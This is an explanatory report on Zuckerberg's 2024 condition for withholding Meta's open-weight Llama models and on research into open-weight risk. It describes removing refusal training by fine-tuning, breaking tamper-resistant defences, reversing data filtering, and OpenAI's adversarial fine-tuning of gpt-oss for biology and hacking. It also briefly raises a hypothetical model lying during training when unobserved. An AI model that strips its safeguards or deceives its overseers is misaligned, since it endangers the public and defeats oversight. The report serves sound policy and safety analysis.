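# Zuckerberg's 2024 condition for withholding Meta's open AI models, and what Meta did afterwards

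## What were Meta's open models, and why does releasing weights matter?

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that produce text by predicting how it continues. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released successive versions between February 2023 and April 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their strongest models on their own servers and sold access to them, while Meta let people download Llama and run it themselves. On 18 April 2024, the day the third generation came out, Dwarkesh Patel published *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview with Meta's chief executive. In it, Zuckerberg favoured open release but said Meta would not openly release a model if its abilities were qualitatively different and the company thought release irresponsible.

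How much such a condition can do depends on what a company hands over when it publishes a model.

### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release advanced open models, describes them as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour. The first two Llama 3 models had 8 billion and 70 billion weights, hence the names 8B and 70B. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Meta trained Llama 3 this way on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), using two purpose-built clusters of about 24,000 graphics processors each (Meta, 2024). The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file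 and a large enough computer can run the model without further help from Meta.

After pre-training, a model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the family, describes a second stage, post-training, in which developers tune the model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Training an existing model further is called fine-tuning, and it takes far less data than pre-training. Meta pre-trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, then turned it into a chat model using 27,540 example exchanges, followed by about 1.4 million human judgements it had collected about which of two answers was better. Fine-tuning can teach a model something new or bring out abilities it already has. Meta found that Llama 3 sometimes produced correct reasoning for a hard question but could not distinguish it from its wrong attempts, and that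 training on ranked answers taught it to do so.

Outsiders with the weights can also fine-tune a model. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned the smallest Llama at modest cost to make Alpaca, which followed instructions about as well as one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Fine-tuning can also train a model to answer requests that its maker had trained it to refuse.

Refusal training is an example of a mitigation, meaning any measure that reduces a model's potential for harm. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training text, or put filters around the finished model to stop bad requests and bad answers. Meta published two such filters alongside Llama 3: Llama Guard 2, a separate model that sorts requests and answers by type of hazard, and Code Shield, which looks for insecure code. Meta recommended that developers check everything going into and coming out of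 the model, but it could run those checks itself only in its own assistant, Meta AI. Being unable to enforce them elsewhere is a real loss, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although some attacks get past them.

### Why "open source" is a disputed name

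An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's products or an API, which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers. Meta usually calls its downloadable models "open source", as Zuckerberg did throughout the interview, but many people who work on open-source software think Meta shouldn't use the term.

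Their complaint is about the licence. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, requires that a licence not discriminate against people or groups, or against fields of activity. OSI found in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that the Llama 2 terms broke both rules, because they limited commercial use for some companies and prohibited certain purposes altogether. A year later, OSI made the same criticism of the Llama 3 series in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*.

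Apart from licensing, another objection to calling most downloadable models "open source" is that they lack the materials needed to rebuild them, which open-source software includes. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" because developers of such models generally keep back the training data and the pipeline that processed it.

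The best-known restriction, in the Llama 3 licence, required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. The limit applied to users in the calendar month before the model's release, so a company that passed it later kept its rights. When the clause first appeared, with Llama 2, Fortune (2023) observed that it seemed to shut out a few of Meta's social media competitors, including Snapchat. Zuckerberg, however, told Patel that it was aimed at cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, which might resell the model, and that he wanted them to negotiate a revenue share with Meta. But the clause covers any company of that size, whatever it plans to do with Llama.

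Nearly everyone else got a free, worldwide licence to use the model, modify it and pass it on. But the Llama 3 licence forbade them to use Llama or its output to improve other language models. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison, shows that Meta dropped this prohibition three months later.

None of this offers much protection against a dangerous model. Meta may terminate the licence of someone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the files. But Meta can't see what happens on a private machine, and someone planning a serious crime is unlikely to worry about breach of contract. So the quarrel over the name is a fair one, but it matters much less for Zuckerberg's condition than whether Meta has released the weights.

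### What a developer cannot take back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have withdrawn its own copy and published a better one, but every copy already downloaded would have kept working as before.

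Meta learned this with its first Llama model. In February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and only for non-commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub complied with Meta's takedown requests, but by then the model had spread through online AI communities that the requests couldn't reach.

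A developer that releases a model's weights gives up more than the ability to recall it. The company behind a closed model sees the requests that arrive, so it can notice a pattern of abuse and close the account responsible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the powers a developer keeps while it holds the weights, which are updating the filters, revoking access, monitoring use and shutting the system down. It has none of these powers over a copy on someone else's computer. The host of a closed model can also fix it for all users at once. A fix to an open-weight model works only where people choose to adopt it, as Tse and colleagues point out, and those who want to use the model for harm have the least reason to do so.

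The difference between open and closed models is easy to exaggerate. Closed models also give harmful answers when users find wordings that get around the safeguards, known as jailbreaks. When the main hosting sites drop an open model, it becomes much harder to get, even if copies survive. The largest open models also require expertise and expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Still, only the developer of a closed model has a chance to respond after something goes wrong.

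The benefits of open weights come from the same loss of central control. Outside researchers can examine a model's internals, which they cannot do through an API. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release allowed independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. An organisation with sensitive records can run a model on its own premises, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can adapt one for themselves. A policy of withholding models whenever in doubt would deny people these benefits.

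Still, a developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, though it can release a closed model's weights at any time. Meta therefore has to apply Zuckerberg's condition before release, based on what it knows by then. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in a Llama model six months after its release, Meta can apply the condition to its next model but not to that one.

### Meta's position on 18 April 2024

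After the leak, Meta changed course and released Llama 2 in July 2023, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, with weights that most businesses could use commercially. Llama 3 followed nine months later. Zuckerberg told Patel that its 8B version was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2, a model almost nine times its size. Fortune (2024) counted Llama among the most popular open models, but also reported growing competition from other open models and from companies selling closed ones.

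The two models released that day were strong for their size but behind the frontier. In Meta's published human evaluations, the 70B model did well against Claude Sonnet, Mistral Medium and GPT-3.5, each a step below its maker's best model. Meta had higher hopes for a model with 405 billion parameters, which was still in training. Zuckerberg said it was already scoring around 85 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with about 82 for the 70B, and he hoped to release it later in the year. His condition for withholding a model might therefore soon apply to this one.

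Patel was 23 at the time and had been running his podcast for about four years. TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024) calls the show one of the most deeply researched on AI and says that people who work on the technology follow it closely. He records long, technical conversations; this one lasted 78 minutes and covered data-centre power supplies, the metaverse and the emperor Augustus. TIME also reports the common criticism that such programmes are too friendly to technology executives and let them ramble. Patel did press Zuckerberg with several follow-up questions on the dangers of open release. But a remark in a conversation is less firm than a company policy, and Zuckerberg offered no document to back it up.

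The remark was still of interest because Meta was then the largest American company releasing the weights of models near the frontier. Google is larger, but its open-weight Gemma models, introduced that February, had 2 and 7 billion parameters and were lightweight relatives of its closed Gemini models. If Meta kept releasing its best models, the public would be able to download something close to the state of the art. Zuckerberg's condition was the only safety limit he had named on those releases.

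Meta's main decisions about releasing models, from that day on, were these:

- **18 April 2024:** Meta releases the weights of Llama 3 8B and 70B.
- **23 July 2024:** Meta releases the weights of Llama 3.1, including the 405B model.
- **5 April 2025:** Meta releases the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. It announces a larger model, Behemoth, and does not release it.
- **April 2026:** Meta launches Muse Spark as a closed model.
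- **10 August 2026:** Meta releases the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of small models, and announces a plan to open Muse Spark 1.2, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*.
- **October 2026:** Meta makes a further open-weight release.

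## What exactly did Zuckerberg say would stop a release?

Zuckerberg stated his safety condition in the interview without being asked for it. Patel had asked whether the arrival of AI mattered as much as the evolution of humans. Zuckerberg replied that intelligence might turn out to be quite separate from consciousness and agency, which would make AI a very valuable tool. Then, at 37:21 in Patel's published transcript, he turned to what Meta would do with its models.

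Zuckerberg said that if at some point there was "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of", and Meta felt that open-sourcing it was not responsible, "then we won't". He was strongly in favour of open source, which he expected to help the community and to let Meta benefit from other people's innovations, but he said "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said nobody could predict where the technology was going, so nobody should be dogmatic about how to develop it, and Meta would consider each release in turn.

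This condition requires both a change in what the model can do and a judgement by Meta that open release would be irresponsible. He defined neither. "Qualitative" suggests a new kind of ability rather than more of an old one, but he didn't say which models the ability must be new compared with. The comparison could be with the previous Llama, the best model people can already download, or the best closed model. The choice matters because a model could be a large advance for Meta yet only do things the public could already do with OpenAI's models.

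Gradual progress makes the word even harder to apply. Earlier in the interview (13:20), Zuckerberg said he didn't believe in a single threshold of intelligence and expected AI to overtake people progressively, as developers added one capability after another. If each Llama is only somewhat better than the last, Meta could find no qualitative change between any model and its predecessor and still, after five releases, have published a model it would have withheld if the improvement had come all at once. He also called the improvement from one generation of Llama to the next "a big step function" (32:08), so perhaps he expected new abilities to arrive in visible jumps, but he didn't say how large a jump would count as a qualitative change.

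### What Meta could not mitigate

Patel asked Zuckerberg what specific change in Llama 4 or Llama 5 would make him unsure about open-sourcing it. Zuckerberg replied (from 38:17) that any product can behave badly, and that this is acceptable as long as its maker can mitigate the behaviour. He said Llama 2 had learned enough about the world to answer some questions that Meta didn't want it to answer, and that Meta had spent a lot of time trying to stop it from helping people commit violence. For him, the question was "what things would we not be able to mitigate after it shows that".

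Zuckerberg gave no example because he thought there were too many kinds of harm to list in advance. He compared this to social media, where Meta had gradually identified 18 or 19 categories of harmful activity and built AI systems to detect them. He expected a similar taxonomy for language models to develop over time. But Meta runs Facebook and Instagram itself, so when it recognises a new kind of harm there, it can start removing the posts that day. It has no such control over copies of Llama on other people's computers.

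Patel's follow-up was close to this point. If the mitigation is fine-tuning, he said, anyone who has the weights can remove it with more fine-tuning. He imagined a future model that could look at a Petri dish, explain why a smallpox sample hadn't grown, and recommend what to change. "That's true," Zuckerberg answered. Most people would use the model as it came, and some people acting in bad faith would try to strip out the safeguards. (Whether any safeguard can survive retraining is a technical matter, which the two men left there.)

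After conceding this, Zuckerberg made a safety argument for releasing models, but did not say that Patel's smallpox model would fail his test. He said that concentrating AI in a few hands could be as dangerous as making it widely available. Someone who knew today about the security holes that others will discover over the next year or two could break into almost any computer system, and he argued that an AI far ahead of all the others might give its owner a similar advantage. Open-source software deals with security holes by spreading each fix to banks, hospitals and governments, and he thought that widely shared AI would keep different systems in check in a similar way. He worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having a uniquely strong AI than about an AI system doing something bad.

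Patel asked how that would stop a biological weapon. Zuckerberg drew his answer from computer security, where an attacker with a weaker AI will succeed less often against a system protected by a stronger one. He admitted that he didn't know whether everything worked that way, and he thought it made sense for worried people to focus on bioweapons. He said developers could try not to train certain knowledge into a model, but a sufficiently bad actor could still be a risk if nobody else had an AI able to understand and counter the threat.

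If withholding a model is itself dangerous, as this argument implies, Meta could admit that a model might do harm and still judge its release "responsible" under the safety condition, because withholding it looked worse. The argument also creates a problem that neither man raised. If Meta built a model far more powerful than anyone else's and withheld it on safety grounds, Meta would be the only institution with an AI that powerful, which is the situation Zuckerberg had just described as the bigger risk.

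### Deception and the next few models

At 47:19, Patel asked about a different kind of case, in which Llama 4 lied during training because it thought nobody was noticing. Zuckerberg said that what he saw in current models was mostly hallucination, meaning false statements with no apparent aim of misleading anyone, and he wondered how one would tell it from deception. The form of deception that worried him most was people using AI to generate misinformation and spread it through networks like Meta's.

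He said some of this abuse is easier to fight than the rest. People who post hate speech don't get better at it from year to year, so Meta's detection systems can get ahead of them. States that interfere in elections study what Meta blocked and change their techniques, though he thought Meta was currently ahead of them too. This is a fair account of content moderation, but it mostly doesn't answer Patel's question about a lying model.

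Shortly before 51:24, Zuckerberg returned to how Meta would decide whether to open-source a model. He said it would consider the behaviours its own staff had seen, what outside researchers had found, and how much of the harm it could mitigate. He was optimistic that Meta would decide to open-source its models for the foreseeable future. When Patel asked about a minute later whether that would include the state-of-the-art models, he said yes, "subject to all the questions that we just talked about" (52:31).

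Zuckerberg gave a similar account in The Verge's *Q&A* the same week. The interviewer asked whether he might ever close a model if winning required it. He answered that Meta leaned towards open-sourcing everything, but couldn't decide to open-source a particular model until it had finished training and gone through all of Meta's safety processes. He didn't think anything Meta or its competitors would be working on in the next year came close to posing existential risks (risks to humanity's survival), so he believed Meta would be able to release its models.

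Zuckerberg was less sure about image generation. Meta was still considering whether releasing it openly would be a net positive, especially in an election year. Programs that made convincing pictures were already common, so this worry had little to do with a qualitative change in ability. Within days of stating his safety condition, Zuckerberg was weighing a reason for withholding a model that was not covered by that condition.

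### The commercial condition

Later in the conversation, Zuckerberg compared investors who couldn't understand why Meta gave its models away with people before the emperor Augustus, who he said understood peace only as a short rest until their enemies attacked again (1:01:15). The investors assumed that open source must be a temporary stage before Meta made things proprietary. He thought they were failing to imagine a way of working that creates many winners. He spoke more warmly about openness here than elsewhere in the conversation, but he made no promise about it.

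Patel returned to the subject of investors at 1:04:53. He asked whether Meta would open-source a model that cost $10 billion and was totally safe, supposing that evaluators had been able to fine-tune it in their tests. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. Patel asked whether it would help, after $10 billion of research and development, and Zuckerberg said Meta would have to evaluate that as time went on.

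Zuckerberg drew on Meta's history to argue that releasing models openly could help the company. Meta doesn't publish the code of products such as Instagram, but it publishes a lot of the infrastructure underneath. Through the Open Compute Project, it had shared its designs for servers, network switches and data centres. Other companies adopted them, suppliers produced more of the same equipment, prices fell, and Meta saved billions of dollars. He hoped for something similar with AI. Meta might spend $100 billion or more over time, so if outsiders found ways to run the models 10% more efficiently, it would save at least $10 billion, enough to pay for Patel's hypothetical model.

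Zuckerberg also resented Apple and Google's control over what other companies can offer on mobile phones. Apple had blocked features that Meta wanted to launch. He didn't want a handful of AI companies with closed models to have the same power over Meta, and he thought many developers felt the same way.

Two things could weaken this case. Zuckerberg said that Meta would not be giving away "some kind of crazy advantage", especially if other competitive models existed, which implies that it might give one away if there were no such models. He also acknowledged that the model might become "more of the product itself". Deciding whether to open-source it would then be "a trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. As far as he could see, Meta wasn't in that position yet.

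The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz picked out this assumption in *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg*, a response to the interview. Mowshowitz wrote that Zuckerberg never expected the AI itself to be the product. He considered this typical of people who favour open weights, since in his view they don't really believe in what future models will be able to do. That is unfair to some of them, because someone can expect very capable models and still fear a monopoly on them. But the criticism fits this interview well, because Zuckerberg's optimism about both safety and economics depended on models remaining useful tools, with rivals close behind, for some years.

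The safety and commercial conditions are hard to separate in practice. A model with a new kind of ability may be more dangerous to release, but it is also likely to be worth more as a product, and at first few other models will be like it. If Meta keeps such a model closed, outsiders can't tell from its abilities which condition was the reason.

### Patel asks for written limits

Patel tried once more at 1:10:55. He wished Meta had a framework, like those of other AI developers, listing concrete findings that would rule out open-sourcing a model, or possibly using it at all. He thought this would make Meta ready when the time came and let other people know what to expect.

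Zuckerberg called this "a fair point on the existential risk side". But Meta was focusing more on what he called content risks, such as a model helping someone commit violence or fraud. He guessed these would remain the main harms in practice for the next generation of models and maybe the one after, and he didn't want to neglect them for more intellectually interesting questions. Patel replied, "Meta's a big company. You can handle both," and changed the subject.

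Mowshowitz said that Zuckerberg "kept dodging" on the idea of a risk policy and that Patel could have pressed him harder. Mowshowitz suspected that Zuckerberg didn't believe the dangerous capabilities would exist. He also suggested that he and Zuckerberg might not disagree much about which capabilities would make open weights unwise, and saw this as another reason for Zuckerberg to name them.

"Dodging" is a little harsh for the earlier exchange, where Zuckerberg at least explained why he wouldn't list harms in advance, but it is accurate for this one. He accepted that Patel was right, gave no sign that Meta would write anything down, and spent the rest of his answer on a different class of harm. His forecast that dangerous abilities were two or three generations away doesn't excuse this. If he was right, Meta had time to decide calmly what it would do about them, which was all Patel was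 asking for. Meta did eventually publish a framework.

### What he said and how others reported it

Patel's transcript is the best text of the interview for most purposes, but a human editor tidied it. Metacast, a podcast app, has an automatic transcript that keeps the hesitations and false starts. The two are most useful together, since the automatic transcript is unreliable by itself. It doesn't show who is speaking, and it drops a negative from Patel's question about deception, so that his hypothetical Llama 4 lies because it thinks he *is* noticing, when he meant that it thinks he isn't.

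They agree on the safety condition. The editor added "however" and removed a "just" before "not responsible", and neither change affects the meaning. Three other edits matter slightly more:

- **Before 51:24.** In the edited text, Zuckerberg says that Meta needs to think about the behaviours it observes, whether in Llama 4 or Llama 6. In the automatic transcript, he starts with "yes it is possible that", lists Llama 4, 5 and 6, and never finishes the thought. He seems to have been about to concede that one of those models might do something worrying.
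- **After 1:11:25.** In his answer about content risks, the automatic transcript has the words "we have lines on", which the editor cut. Meta apparently had some limits in 2024 on what its models should help people do. He didn't describe them, and limits on a model's answers are not the same as limits on releasing it.
- **On concentrated power.** Where the edited text has "an untrustworthy actor", the automatic transcript has him talking about an actor that "you don't trust", whoever that may be "from wherever you sit". The spoken version is fairer, since some listeners would have put Meta in that role.

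Readers can check such details in the video, which Marquette University holds as Zuckerberg and Patel's *Interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Llama 3, $10B Models, Caesar Augustus* (2024). It is in the *Zuckerberg Videos* collection of the Zuckerberg Files, an archive that aims to hold everything Zuckerberg has said in public.

In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, Nolan (2025) summarised the safety condition in Fortune as a remark that open-sourcing might not be safe after a significant change in AI capabilities, and rightly observed that it gave Zuckerberg some wiggle room. The summary is reasonable, but it loses two details of his wording. Zuckerberg said "qualitative", whereas a "significant" change could be a large improvement of an ordinary kind. He also said "we feel", and without those words readers may think he was describing a fact about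 a model that anyone could establish, rather than a decision for Meta to make.

The commercial condition was more distorted in The Decoder's *Why Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg is willing to give away*, which said Zuckerberg would open-source such a model if it passed safety tests and benefited everyone involved. But Patel brought up the safety tests in his question, as something to take for granted, and Zuckerberg's answer was about "helping us", meaning Meta. The Decoder made his self-interested statement sound more generous, though it did report his doubts about a model that becomes a product.

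### What would break the condition

Under Zuckerberg's safety condition, Meta would not open-source a model if there were a qualitative change in its abilities and Meta judged that releasing it openly would be irresponsible. He didn't say that this was the only reason Meta would withhold a model, and he gave another later in the same interview.

Zuckerberg gave one reason for withholding a model and didn't rule out others. So if Meta withholds a model, nobody can conclude from that alone that Meta found it dangerous. Meta might have found it too valuable to give away or too poor to be worth publishing, and neither decision would break Zuckerberg's word.

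A decision to stop open releases altogether would not have contradicted what Zuckerberg told Patel either. He spoke of looking at each release separately, and described himself as inclined towards open source but not bound to it. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reports that he told investors in July 2025 that Meta had never open-sourced everything it made, which is consistent with that position. By the same reasoning, withholding one model on safety grounds would not commit Meta to withholding the next.

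Meta would clearly break the condition only if it judged that releasing a model's weights was irresponsible and then released them anyway. Strictly, the model would also need to show a qualitative change in its abilities, but Meta could hardly defend a release it considered irresponsible by saying that those abilities were of a familiar kind.

Meta could easily keep this condition, and the words "we feel" make it easier still. Meta would keep it even if it released a model after wrongly judging the release to be responsible. That holds even if the mistake was careless, because a company that hardly tests its models will seldom feel that a release is irresponsible. Zuckerberg mentioned safety processes to The Verge, so he presumably didn't have carelessness in mind, but he didn't commit Meta to any particular test in either interview. He also left Meta as the only judge of its own releases.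 More than two years later, he said that an independent board would approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

Another gap in the condition is that it applies only to open-sourcing a model. Meta could decide that a model was too dangerous to open-source and still put it into WhatsApp and Instagram. That might be sensible, since Meta would keep its filters and its ability to switch the model off, but the condition would not necessarily keep a dangerous model away from the public. Patel's proposed framework could have stopped both the open-source release and the use in Meta's apps.

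Outsiders can see whether a model's weights are available, read whatever test results Meta publishes, and test a model themselves once Meta has released it. If they found that a released Llama model gave serious help with smallpox, that would show that Meta was wrong to release it, but not that Meta thought so at the time. To prove a breach, they would need evidence of Meta's own judgement, such as an internal warning that managers overruled or a published risk rating above Meta's own limit. If Meta withholds a model, outsiders can't test it and have to rely on what Meta discloses and what its employees tell reporters.

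### Four questions for each model

Given these limits, a fair assessment of any Meta model has to keep four questions apart.

1. **Was the model released, and in what form?** Meta can publish a model's weights, offer the model only through its own apps or an API, or keep it inside the company. Announcing a model and promising to open it later are not the same as releasing it.
2. **What capability did anyone find?** This means evidence from tests that the model could do something new and dangerous. A high score on a general benchmark isn't enough, and neither is the lack of a dangerous result if nobody ran the relevant test.
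3. **Could Meta mitigate the harm in that form of release?** This was Zuckerberg's own test at 38:17, and the answer can differ for a single model. Mowshowitz read Meta's documentation for Llama 3 as treating safety as a property of a particular deployment, and not of the model. A filter on Meta's servers may be enough for Meta AI and useless for a downloaded copy.
4. **What reason did Meta give, or did others report?** An official explanation and an account from unnamed employees are both evidence, and both can mislead. A company that keeps a valuable model to itself has a motive to cite safety, because that sounds better than profit. An admission that a model was disappointing does the company no favours, so it deserves more trust.

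## Can harm be mitigated when anyone can retrain the model?

Zuckerberg conceded Patel's objection (41:04) that anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune its safeguards away. But over the next five minutes he gave two reasons open release might still be safe: widely available AI would help defenders keep attackers in check, and developers could leave some dangerous knowledge out of a model's training. If neither works, Meta can do very little to mitigate harm from an open model, and his condition would rule out openly releasing any model that could help someone do great harm.

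### Why refusal training is weak protection

Refusal training mostly changes which requests a model answers and leaves in place what it learned in pre-training, which may include how to make a weapon. A little more training can therefore make the model answer requests it used to refuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that this may be why researchers have long struggled to make safeguards that last.

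When Zuckerberg spoke, it was already publicly known that retraining could undo a model's safety training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper against restricting open weights, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers did this to both Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service cost them less than $0.20.

Researchers have since designed many training methods meant to make models resist tampering. Their inventors often report that a model withstands thousands of hostile training examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other teams tried to break such defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The claims are also hard to compare because papers use different attacks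 and measures of success. To make results comparable, *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering.

Zuckerberg was probably right that most people will use a model as it comes, but that helps only with some harms. Harassment falls sharply if refusals stop 99 out of 100 would-be harassers, but if a model can help someone start an epidemic, one person using it without refusals is enough. That person doesn't need to know how to retrain a model. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for anyone to download. People have already made thousands of such versions of open models, according to Casper and colleagues.

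*The Open-Weight Paradox* draws a different lesson from the 2024 experiment. It argues that government restrictions on open weights would leave the underlying weakness in place, because companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models. A closed model isn't automatically safe, but the company running it has other protections and can repair the model if it proves weak. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, describes an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested an early variant of this OpenAI model with the external biological filters switched off, and the variant rarely refused requests for help with evading safety screening. Variants with the full safeguards refused throughout, and after SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused even without the filters. If the weights had been published, neither the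 filters nor the repair would have been much use.

### Would shared AI stop the attackers?

The case for sharing is strongest in software security. If a public model is good at finding security holes, attackers will use it, but so will the people who maintain the software. Maintainers need to find and fix a hole only once, and an attacker's secret knowledge of a hole loses most of its value as soon as somebody else reports it. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines, so they can respond to an attack without depending on a few closed providers.

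However, the defenders in Zuckerberg's example (46:13) had the stronger AI, whereas publishing a model gives both sides the same one. The defenders then need another advantage, such as more computing power or more time. Time matters a lot because fixes reach some machines late and others never. According to Tse and colleagues, whether open release makes society safer depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than the models improve and reach attackers.

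A developer can give defenders some of that time by releasing a model in stages. The Chinese company Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model first, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Zuckerberg's argument works better for a staged release than for one that reaches everyone on the same day.

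Zuckerberg's argument works much less well for biological weapons, where he admitted he didn't know that it held. Protecting people from a disease is harder than patching software, because a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections, while a contagious disease spreads by itself. The best version of his argument is that society can put up barriers in advance, such as making DNA suppliers screen their orders, which Tse and colleagues mention. That would help, but it doesn't require open weights, since DNA suppliers and vaccine makers could use closed models. Publishing a dangerous biology model would clearly help attackers, but the benefit to defenders is much less clear.

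### Leaving knowledge out of training

If a model never learned something, removing its refusals won't expose that knowledge, so someone would have to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues tested how hard that is by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the main training text. For the last phase of training, a milder version added a small classifier that kept flagged documents it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

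The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% by chance, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version that didn't show the choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance in other subjects didn't suffer.

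O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly broke those other defences but restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

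This is a real improvement, but even 10,000 steps is not much work. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expected getting the text to be the main obstacle. The research dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect.

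Filtering also did not stop the models from using an answer when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract containing it. Adding a post-training defence helped, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. An attacker who can find the right document could read it without a model, so the extra help may be small. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether a large model trained without material on a subject uses retrieved documents as well as one trained with it.

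Filtering also has to be thorough. When OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss, it reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. After they removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini.

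Work in 2026 has improved the filtering of training data but has not made it secure. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents was ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading method of "unlearning", which is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. *DETER* (2026) explores using the excluded text during pre-training to make the model harder to fine-tune on that subject later.

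Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested filtering on models that predict protein sequences. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected the rest, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and cost $47 to $79 for the hardest task on the largest model. Most data in this field is public, so collecting it is less of an obstacle.

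The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. But even a hundredfold increase would bring it to only about $8,000, which wouldn't stop a determined group. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering might have to be combined with limits on who can get the model or the dangerous data. This matters for release decisions because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish weights, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes.

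Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can keep a model ignorant of a whole scientific field, but doesn't reliably stop it from being abusive or willing to help with crimes, because neither takes much special knowledge. They consider it an open question whether filtering works against hacking, because attacking and defending a system require overlapping knowledge. Sharing AI, Zuckerberg's other reply, may help with software security, where filtering is difficult, but it does little to defend against biological threats, where filtering may help.

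### Testing the model an attacker would have

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could. Most developers instead test the model they are about to publish, with its refusals in place. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

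The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on 264 hacking exercises. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts. Testing only the released version would have given a perfect safety result for weights that contained most of the answers.

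Even so, the biology version scored lower than OpenAI's closed o3 model on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its level for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In outside tests by SecureBio, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The hacking version gained little from its extra training, and neither it nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints.

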